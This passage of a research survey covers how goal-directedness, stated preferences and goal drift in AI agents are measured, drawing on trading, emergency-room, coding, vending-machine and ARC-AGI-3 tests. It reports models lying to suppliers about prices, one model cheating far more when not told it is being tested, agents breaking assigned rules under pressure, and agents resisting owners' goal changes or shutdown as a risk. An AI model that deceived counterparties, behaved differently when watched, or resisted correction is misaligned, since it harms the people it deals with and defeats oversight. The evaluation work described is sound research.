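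The score measures evidence, so it grows with the number of decisions. Over ten such choices the first mouse's total is 1.93, so the cheese hypothesis typically makes its behaviour about seven times as likely as random choice does. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 per choice, the same as one that always runs towards it, because its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving worse-than-random results a minus sign would distinguish the two mice.

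On the CoinRun training levels, MEG would not separate "reach the coin" from "reach the end", because an agent pursuing either goal would make the same moves. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, MEG describes behaviour only under the conditions of the test. They also prove that if an agent can affect an end only through a particular means, it appears at least as goal-directed towards the means as towards the end. A mouse that needs to press a lever to get cheese would seem to want the lever pressed at least as much as it wants the cheese. To find out which the mouse wants, the tester has to break the connection between them, for instance by disconnecting the lever.

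When the tester doesn't know the goal, they can use the method to search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. The result may be narrower than the real goal. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded a simulated agent for reaching any of up to four squares. The best policy always headed for the nearest ones, so the search found strong evidence of a goal that covered only those squares.

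Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their most persuasive argument is that the same behaviour can fit goals described at many levels of detail. A tennis player might want to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Every description adds another hypothesis, and the list has no natural end. They also point out that a second mouse competing for the same cheese makes the calculation far harder, because each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do.

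This means that computation cannot identify *the* goal of an agent, but a tester rarely needs it to. If an agent has been told to cut an energy bill, the tester needs to distinguish that goal from a few alternatives that would cause trouble, such as "cut all spending" or "make the bill look smaller". The tester can do this by putting the agent in a situation where these goals lead to different actions, even if finer distinctions remain open.

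### Comparing achievement with ability

MEG has another limitation. A mouse with a poor sense of smell and a mouse with little interest in cheese may both go the right way 80% of the time and get the same score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what its measured abilities would allow:

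$$GD = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full ability}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

$R$ is the result on the task. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one any number of times. A single measurement of an 8 cm block is typically wrong by about 0.8 cm, but the average of 16 measurements would typically be wrong by only 0.2 cm. The researchers first tested the model on measuring alone and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers built by a model that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

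When there are four blocks, a tower of two random ones averages 15 cm, and a tower of the tallest two averages 17 cm. If the simulation predicts 16.8 cm and the model's real towers average 16.2 cm, the model has achieved 1.2 cm of the predicted 1.8 cm gain over random choice, so its score is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, some of them at least a year old, and found that most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Encouragement in the system prompt only partly improved the results. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score depends on the model as well as the task.

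The method depends on the model using its full ability in the separate ability test. If the model above had measured carelessly there too, the simulation might have predicted only 16.4 cm, and the same towers would have scored 1.2/1.4, or 0.86, making the model look more committed to the goal. A low score is also ambiguous. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, as Everitt and colleagues point out, so a model that skips measurements may be pursuing those goals rather than none. The formula measures commitment to the assigned goal and can't identify a competing one.

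A tester can look for rival goals by adding something tempting but useless. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B a map of a small grid and told it to reach a target square. On some grids it had to collect a key to open a door, which it did every time. On others there was a key but no door. The model still picked up the key in 17% of these runs, and 75% of its wasted moves led towards the key. When there were two equally short paths and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It probably did so because keys are nearly always useful in the games and stories it learned from, much as running right had always worked in CoinRun, and not because it had formed a goal of owning keys.

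Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity and used it to reconstruct a rough map of where the model and the target were. They argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify a system's goal, because a system with the wrong goal might behave well during a test if that served its purposes. Internal evidence could help identify such a system's goal, but recognising an unknown goal is much harder than locating the target on a map. Rajcic and Søgaard add that researchers who infer goals from internal activity still have to decide how much detail to describe them in.

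### Fitting one utility function to stated preferences

A more direct approach is to ask the model what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and made them choose. They then tested whether a single scale of value could account for a model's answers. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. To predict a choice between outcomes $x$ and $y$, the tester first calculates

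$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

and then uses the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, to convert $z$ into the probability of choosing $x$. If the average utilities are 1 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, $z$ is 0.6/0.6 = 1 and the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time.

No such scale can represent preferences that form a circle, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Choosing by coin toss would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three options. Mazeika and colleagues found circles in fewer than 1% of sets in the largest models, and coherence generally increased with model size. They conclude that language models have value systems of their own. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models. The fitted scales predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average,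 so the basic finding holds up well.

The objections are about how far these scales apply beyond the questions used to build them. The order of the options can influence an answer, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the results. Pooling cancels a bias towards the first option but also hides it, because a model that always picks the first option appears indifferent between all the options.

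Changing the content slightly causes more trouble. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the statements step by step in 100 series. In an invented example, a model that would sacrifice a painting to save two people should also sacrifice it to save three. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% for coherence and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3%, so larger models weren't always more coherent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) studies a different task, in which models judge from a written description what a person would want, but its warning applies here too. Even a good fit to one utility function holds only for the items, questions and prompt wording in the test. A tester should therefore fit the scale to one set of phrasings and check its predictions on another.

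A model's stated preferences may also have little to do with how it acts. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a "utility-behavior gap" in its subtitle. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain outcomes and inferred their preferences from those choices. The inferred preferences described the models' actions much better than the stated ones did. Coherent answers to a questionnaire are some evidence that a model has consistent opinions, but weak evidence about what it will pursue as an agent.

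### Whether goals belong in the definition

Those who include autonomy or goal-setting in general intelligence have a good practical argument. Large tasks don't come with a list of steps, so somebody has to choose the intermediate goals. If a person does that for the system every hour, the person supplies part of the intelligence. Voss therefore requires learning that serves "varying and novel goals and sub-goals". A system that loses track of what it is doing after a day also can't do most jobs, even if it answers questions well.

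The opposing argument is that an ability is separate from the purpose it serves. A chess player is no worse at chess for playing because a friend asked. *Levels of AGI* separates autonomy from its levels of performance for a similar reason, since people may choose to give a very capable system little freedom. Self-formed goals are also hard to score. ARC-AGI-3 can score a player because every level has one correct target, but testers have no answer key for what an agent should want when nobody has given it a task.

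Burnell and colleagues take a position between the two. Their taxonomy covers whether a system *can* set and keep a goal, but they leave which goals it tends to adopt to their separate evaluation of propensities.

That division seems right for most claims about AGI. Showing that a system can replace an unsupervised worker requires evidence that it can choose sensible sub-goals and keep to an assigned goal, but not that it invents its own goals, which few employers would want. A stricter definition, such as Roli and colleagues' requirement that an AI refine its own goals, needs a separate test, and the result should have a different name.

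### Firm goals and correction

Making stable goals part of the criterion could also encourage developers to build dangerous systems. An agent determined to reach a goal has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it, including its operators' attempts to switch it off or change its goal. Langosco and colleagues raise this possibility for highly advanced systems. They add that a capable agent with the wrong goal can do much more harm than an incompetent one, because it uses its skills to pursue that goal. Everitt and colleagues accept that developers could increase the risk by training models to score well on their measure, but they think the benefits of the measure outweigh this risk.

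Firmness is harmless in principle if the goal itself includes accepting correction. An assistant firmly committed to doing what its owner currently wants will stop when the owner says so. But this depends on the agent really having that goal and not one that merely looked the same in training, and the coin runner's designers could have been just as confident that their agent had the goal they intended.

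A test of stability has to distinguish pressure that the agent should resist from instructions that it should follow. Suppose a tester runs 80 trials with distractions and 20 in which the owner legitimately changes the goal. One agent never changes its goal. Another follows all 20 of the owner's changes but gives in to five distractions. The first agent scores higher if the tester counts how often each agent keeps its original goal (100% against 75%), but lower if the tester counts correct responses (80% against 95%). The tester should also report the two kinds of trial separately, because an overall score of 80% doesn't show that the first agent ignored its owner every time.

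## Testing whether an agent keeps its goal

*Goal drift* is the movement of an agent's behaviour away from its assigned goal over time. A single run can't show it. If an agent told to cut emissions puts 60% of its money into clean companies, it may have slipped from 80%, or it may never have managed more than 60%. A tester therefore has to compare runs:

1. Assign the goal in the system prompt.
2. Build an environment in which this goal and a competing one call for different actions.
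3. Record a baseline run without pressure.
4. Repeat the run with pressure towards the competing goal, or with a temporary task that serves it.
5. Compare what the agent did in the two runs. Its own account of its goal is useful extra evidence, but an agent can state its goal correctly and still act against it.

The comparison has to cover many steps because drift builds up from actions that each look plausible, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

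### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a test of this kind that later researchers have reused. The agent manages shares for the fictional firm Apex Capital and has one of two goals, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. At each step, which represents one quarter, the agent reads the news and the latest prices, then buys and sells shares. The researchers divided the shares into two groups, one for each goal, so that no purchase serves both.

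| Setting | What the agent faces | Quarters scored |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Only its instructions, with no shares and no pressure | Same as the run it is compared with |
| Pressure | Messages that favour the competing goal | 30 |
| Goal switching | A temporary phase on the competing goal, then a return to the assigned one | 10 |
| Both | The same switch, with pressure after it | 10 |

The pressure comes from news of successful rivals, emails from unhappy investors and distracting technical questions. If the agent drifts, it also receives articles praising the new strategy. No message contains a direct order to change its goal. Appeals to the agent's helpfulness, such as an email about struggling pension funds, made it drift more effectively than blunt demands did.

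In the goal-switching setting, the prompt might tell the agent to maximise profit until the firm manages $5 billion, and then to minimise emissions. The firm reaches $5 billion at a fixed time whatever the agent does, but the agent has to look up the amount and notice that the profit phase has ended.

Arike and colleagues use two formulas. Let $\phi$ be the share of the available money that the agent puts into shares that serve its assigned goal, with $b$ for the baseline run and $e$ for the run under test. *Drift through action* is

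$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

If the agent invests 80% in line with its goal at baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Money left idle counts against the agent, because the simulation keeps reminding it to invest.

*Drift through inaction* applies after a temporary phase, when the agent still owns shares it bought for the other goal. If $\psi$ is the proportion of the final portfolio in those shares,

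$$GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

Suppose an agent owns $100 million of polluting shares when the temporary phase ends. Over the next ten quarters it invests $100 million in clean companies but sells nothing. All its purchases are clean, so its drift through action is zero. But if prices haven't moved, half its portfolio is still polluting. It held no polluting shares at baseline, so its drift through inaction is 0.5.

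Both formulas turn negative differences into zero before the researchers average over 20 pairs of runs, so chance alone can produce a positive score. If an agent scores 0.1 above its baseline in half the pairs and 0.1 below in the other half, its average change is zero but its average drift is 0.05. Drift through action also can't exceed the baseline, so an agent whose investments are only 50% correct without pressure can have a drift score of at most 0.5. Testers should also publish the baseline and the raw differences.

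The four models date from 2024, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. Under the plain profit prompt, the stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted further than the two smaller ones. But when the agent had to switch goals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted by far the least. After 64 quarters on the temporary goal, it drifted only slightly, and only by failing to sell, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16.

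Longer temporary phases caused more drift, and experiments by Arike and colleagues suggest that this is because agents imitate whatever their record shows them doing. When the researchers replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. When they instead replaced the temporary phase with equally long filler, drift was much lower in nearly every case, which suggests that the instructions being further back in the text doesn't fully explain the drift. However, most of the correlations behind the imitation explanation weren't statistically significant.

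### Drift inherited from another agent

If agents imitate their record, they should keep to their goal when the record is good and drift from it when the record is bad. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift* with five newer models from 2025, running two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Under the original pressure, all of them kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters with only minor fluctuations.

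The researchers then gave the models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted towards low-emission shares, and let them manage the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually made it worse. With reasoning turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically named the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a harder version, where GPT-4o mini's record included 32 quarters on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. The ten-quarter test used a single GPT-4o mini record, so another record might produce more or less drift. But a test that only starts agents from a clean record would have missed the problem, which could arise whenever one agent takes over another's unfinished work.

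Menon and colleagues also changed the formula. If $A_t$ is the money in shares that serve the goal at time $t$, $M_t$ the money in shares that serve the competing goal and $B_t$ the total budget, drift is

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{A_t - M_t}{B_t}\right)$$

A portfolio that entirely serves the goal scores 0, and one that entirely serves the competing goal scores 1. The newer formula measures drift at one moment, whereas the original drift through action covers everything since scoring began. Suppose an agent receives $1 million a quarter for 30 quarters. It buys the wrong shares for the first ten quarters, then sells them all and buys only the right ones. If prices stay the same, it has had $40 million to invest, including the $10 million from the sale, and has put $30 million of that into the right shares. Its drift through action is 0.25 against a perfect baseline, but the newer formula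 gives 0 at the end because the agent then holds only the right shares.

The newer formula also combines action and inaction, since old shares that the agent fails to sell count towards $M_t$. Its weakness is that it subtracts no baseline, so an agent that picked shares at random would score about 0.5 even without pressure.

The researchers built a simulated emergency room to see whether the findings held elsewhere. The agent has to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however ill they are, while patients die and a television station investigates the hospital. Drift is the fraction of pairs of one insured and one uninsured patient in which the uninsured patient is ahead. Three insured and two uninsured patients make six such pairs. In the order insured, uninsured, insured, uninsured, insured, the uninsured patient is ahead in three of them, so drift is 0.5.

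Most of the newer models resisted pressure here too, and they recovered from GPT-4o mini's record much more often than in the trading test. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task may be the main reason, since sorting a queue leaves less room for doubt than managing a portfolio. Inherited drift depends heavily on the environment, so results from one environment may not hold in another.

The emergency room scenario also shows that low drift isn't always good. An agent with a perfect score would treat an insured patient with a sprained wrist before a dying uninsured one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning was one of two models that drifted under pressure. It may have objected to the goal rather than lost sight of it, but the drift score would be the same either way.

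### Coding agents drift towards security and privacy

The competing goal may be one that the model learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, such as a rule to export user records without anonymising them. The agents then added 12 features to a program, in random order so that harder ones didn't always come last. For each pair of values, the researchers ran the test with a rule favouring each value in turn, with and without pressure from code comments that argued against the rule.

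GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke a rule against anonymising records when comments argued for privacy. When the rule required anonymity and the comments argued for more useful data, they almost never broke it. In another pair of opposing rules, GPT-5 mini had to favour speed over repeated security checks. Under pressure, it broke this rule in every run by the ninth feature, but it did not drift this way when the rule favoured security. If Saebo and colleagues had tested only one direction, they might have concluded that GPT-5 mini gives in to comments in general, or that it never does, depending on the direction they chose.

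Grok Code Fast 1, however, drifted most clearly away from privacy, so drift doesn't always favour the more cautious value. The study covers only three pairs of safety-related values and small programs in which the agent must choose between two options.

### A simulated year in business

The trading test lasts at most a few dozen quarters, or a little over 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). In Vending-Bench, created by the company Andon Labs, agents run a simulated vending-machine business for much longer. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that runs of the original version exceeded 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a "meltdown", and it rarely recovered. These meltdowns weren't clearly related to how full the model's context was, so running out of memory doesn't explain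 them.

In the current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. The system prompt explicitly makes the agent's final bank balance the only measure of success.

In a test where models run a vending machine for a year, Gemini 4 Carbon had averaged $16,484 by mid-November 2026, GPT-6 Astra $15,515, and Claude Fable 5.2, in 12th place, $9,628. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported these scores in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could make roughly $63,000 in a year, about four times what the best of these models earned.

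The balance is poor evidence about goal stability, though. The test has no competing goal, and an agent may earn little because it is bad at bargaining. The record of actions is more useful. Andon Labs found that the top models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year, which suggests that they didn't abandon the task or get stuck. A tester could also compare the quality of an agent's decisions in the first and last months. An average across runs can also hide rare meltdowns. If one run in ten ended in a meltdown, a test of five runs would include none 59% of the time.

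An agent may also keep its assigned goal but drop other standards, such as honesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 once cut the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged the lower amounts. Since models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. GPT-6 Astra never lied and still earned more than any of the three, so success didn't require dishonesty. A test that scores only the assigned goal would rate an honest agent and a dishonest one equally if they finished with the same balance.

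Another problem is that Fable 5.2 suspected all year that it was in a test, and it recalled details from the benchmark's paper. When a supplier closed, it suspected a set-up. It placed small orders and paid about 40% more than it needed to for the same goods, although Andon Labs thinks excessive caution explains only part of its low score.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave better. In a quick experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses the term *evaluation invariance* for how far a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A tester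 can run a stability test with and without a line saying that it is a test. If the agent drifts only without the line, the stability seen with it probably won't hold in ordinary use.

### Forgetting, unclear instructions and lack of skill

A drift score shows that behaviour changed, but several causes could produce the same score. The tester can separate them by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Change to the test | Result if the cause is right |
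|---|---|---|
| The agent has forgotten the goal | Repeat the goal just before the decision | Drift disappears |
| The instructions are unclear | Spell out what the goal requires | Drift disappears |
| The agent lacks the skill | Remove the pressure and the competing goal | The errors remain |
| The agent is imitating its record | Give it a record of good decisions | Drift disappears |

Forgetting is common because many harnesses replace older parts of a long conversation with a short summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. They never did while the rule was still in the conversation. After the harness had summarised the conversation, they broke it in 30% of episodes. When the harness put the rule back after each summary, the figure returned to zero.

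In another of Chen's experiments, the model GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time after reading a summary that left it out, but never after reading the same summary with the rule restored. A tester who saw only the emails might have concluded that the model was disregarding the rule, when the cause was its omission from the summary. Such an omission can't explain the drift in the trading test, because there the goal stays in the system prompt. Chen likewise found no increase in violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved.

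Unclear instructions explain some, but not all, of the drift in the trading test. Under the earlier prompt, the agent had to use its whole quarterly budget, but it was unclear whether that included money already invested. Menon and colleagues added an instruction to also sell old shares that no longer served the goal. GPT-5-mini then followed the goal consistently after taking over from GPT-4o mini, which it hadn't done under the earlier prompt. Most other models improved slightly or not at all.

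Lack of skill is harder to rule out, because a baseline run catches errors that the agent makes from the start but not those that appear only as the task grows more complicated. In one of Saebo and colleagues' tests, the agents had to write passwords directly into the code. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke this rule more often as the task went on, even without pressure. A second model read their output and found no explicit plan to break the rule, which suggests that they were simply failing to follow it. In the test that set speed against security, the same check found a stated plan in every GPT-5 mini run by the ninth feature. Such a plan can show that a violation was deliberate, but an agent may not write down its reasons, so the lack of a plan doesn't prove that a violation was accidental.

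Some cases remain ambiguous. In one of Menon and colleagues' runs, Qwen3-235B wrote that profit was its only objective and identified the low-emission shares it should sell. It then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders", although its prompt included an instruction to use all its funds. Forgetting or lack of skill probably doesn't explain this, since the model had stated the goal and could use the selling tool. It may have been too passive, or it may have been repeating what it had done in earlier quarters.

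### Telling stability from rigidity

An agent also has to switch goals when its owner changes them, and Menon and colleagues tested this with *goal reversal*. A model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make emissions the goal for another ten. They counted the switch as successful if the model's average drift from the old profit goal was above 0.8. High drift was therefore a success here, although it would have been a failure in the original test.

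In a separate test, the agent received a system prompt to maximise profit, followed immediately by a user message to minimise emissions.

| Model (reasoning off for the last three) | After the system prompt changes | When a user contradicts the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Adopts the new goal | Always follows the system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopts the new goal | Usually follows the user |
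| Qwen3-235B | Keeps the old goal | More often follows the system prompt |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Keeps the old goal | Usually follows the user |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored the new system prompt but gave way to the user, so either test alone would have made it look consistently rigid or consistently pliable. One explanation is that it didn't notice the rewritten prompt, because no message announced the change and its own decisions over 15 quarters had followed the old one. With reasoning turned on, it usually switched to the new goal. In one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate", apparently mistaking the owner's change of mind for its own error. A test of whether agents accept correction should therefore announce the change in a message as well as in the prompt.

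Imitation could explain all three of Qwen3-235B's main results, because each time the model continued the behaviour in the record. It kept its goal under pressure when its own record was good, drifted when given GPT-4o mini's record of drifting, and stayed with the old goal after the prompt reversed it. Its apparent stability in the original test may therefore have come from repeating its earlier behaviour rather than from commitment to the goal. This explanation isn't certain, because the researchers also applied pressure against the new goal after the reversal, but it fits the results better than a firm attachment to profit does.

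To measure the difference between stability and rigidity, a tester can send the same request from different people. The system prompt should say who may change the goal, and the agent needs a reliable way to tell who sent a message. The useful number is how much more often the agent changes its goal for an authorised person than for anyone else. Here are three invented agents:

| Agent | Changes goal for its owner | Changes goal for others | Difference |
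|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Pliable | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Stable | 95% | 5% | 90 points |

A conventional drift test includes only requests from people without authority, so the rigid agent would get the best score.

Some of the drift in existing tests may be reasonable obedience. The strongest comment in Saebo and colleagues' privacy test is presented as a mandatory notice that bans exporting user data without anonymising it, effective immediately, with violations to be reported to a vice-president. An employee who saw such a notice might well believe the rules had changed. The best response would probably be to stop and ask, but Saebo and colleagues count switching as a violation and leave refusals out of the score. A test designer could give the agent a way to contact the owner and count asking as a separate outcome. The owner's answer would settle which goal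 the agent should pursue, and the tester could score the agent's later actions against that goal.

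## Deciding whether the model or the whole system is under test

Chen's agents broke a rule because the harness had left it out of a summary, so the fault lay in the software around the model. Harnesses can affect tests of ability just as much. In 2026, switching harnesses often changed a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 25 points or more, and model developers and test designers disagreed about which score to believe.

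### The scores of 2026

ARC Prize's *standard* harness gives every model the same minimal interface. Its *Provider Adapter* harness also uses the memory features that each developer built for its own models. The semi-private games are hidden from developers and harder than the public ones.

| 2026 | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 | Standard | Semi-private | All below 1% |
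| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | Semi-private | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | Public | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
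| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 100% |

The two results on public games come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, compares OpenAI's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's harness multiplied Sol's public score by 2.9. If it did the same on the semi-private games, Sol would score about 22% there, below Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that a short testing window allowed only one reasoning setting, so Opus 5 might have scored higher with another.

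In September many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that these scores come from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Even this comparison assumes that the standard harness stays the same, and it had already changed once. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invites the model to pass information on to its next move.

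The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one score per model without naming the harness, and lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also gives scores on the standard harness, where Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon falls from 97.5% to 49.8%.

### What the harness discarded after each move

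A model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so anything it learns about a game has to be in the text it receives before each move. Most current models write private reasoning first and then a visible reply. OpenAI describes what the official harness did with both in July:

1. It sent the model the current grid and a record of past moves, with the brief notes that accompanied them.
2. The model reasoned in private and replied with an action and any new notes.
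3. The harness carried out the action and kept the reply, but discarded the reasoning.
4. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages.

Suppose a model presses a key and sees a shape turn. It reasons that the shape now matches the pattern on a door and that it should fetch a second piece before going there, but its visible reply contains only the name of the next key. On the next move, the model's input shows which keys it pressed and that the shape turned, but not its earlier reasoning. It has to work everything out again and may reach a different conclusion.

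Deleting old messages adds to the problem. A grid has 4,096 cells, so 175,000 characters can hold at most 42 complete grids. Level 6 of the game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so even an efficient player would lose the start of the level before finishing it.

OpenAI changed two settings. *Retained reasoning* keeps the private reasoning in the conversation, so the model gets it back with every new move. *Compaction* summarises a conversation that has grown too long, instead of deleting its oldest part as the official harness does. Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled. Sol also produced a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch each time. OpenAI changed both settings at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Compaction can also lose information, as Chen's experiments showed.

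ARC Prize later tested Astra on the semi-private games at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much reasoning the model does before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
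| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Reasoning effort hardly affected Astra's results with the Provider Adapter, but with the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. This is probably because the standard harness keeps the model's visible replies but discards its private reasoning. A model without private reasoning has to think in its visible replies, so its thinking is kept.

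### Two explanations for the same failures

Before OpenAI published its diagnosis, ARC Prize had blamed the models. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff used AI coding agents to compare 160 replays with the correct strategies, then checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18% on the semi-private games with the standard harness. The analysis found three common failures:

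- **Noticing an effect without finding the rule.** In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by move 4 that one key rotated a container and saw by move 6 that another dipped it in paint. It never combined the two to reproduce the target picture.
- **Mistaking the game for a familiar one.** GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as the arcade game Breakout.
- **Winning a level without understanding it.** In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished level 1 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. Level 2 required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets.

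ARC Prize concluded that Opus 4.7 settled on wrong theories too confidently, while GPT-5.5 couldn't settle on a theory. In ar25, GPT-5.5 correctly identified a mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

Discarded reasoning would explain GPT-5.5's behaviour well, since a model that has to interpret the game anew at every move will probably keep changing its interpretation. It doesn't explain Opus 4.7's behaviour in ka59 well, because the model kept a mistaken theory from one level to the next. The model formed that theory itself, though the visible notes may have preserved it.

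OpenAI's method was better for separating the two explanations because it changed the harness and kept the model the same. It's hard to tell from a replay alone whether a model never formed a rule or formed it and then lost it. But OpenAI tested Sol, a later model, so its result doesn't establish why GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed. Rerunning those two models with their reasoning retained would establish that. The harness caused much of Sol's low score but not all of it, since Sol still scored only 38.3% with both settings on, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

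The headline of Constantin's article goes too far for the same reason. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter added 36 points to Astra's score, but Astra had already scored 55 points more than Sol with the standard harness. The share of the gain credited to the harness also depends on which change is counted first. Using the rough estimate of 22% for Sol with the Provider Adapter, changing the harness first adds about 15 points, and then changing the model adds about 77. The same memory features were evidently worth more to the stronger model, so the harness's share can't be given as a single figure.

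### A harness that solved one game and failed another

Retained reasoning contains no information about the games, but a harness can also include strategies that people worked out. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on all 25 public games. Duke University's harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. The technical report on *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that engineered harnesses are not useful for measuring progress towards AGI, because their benefits don't carry over to unseen games.

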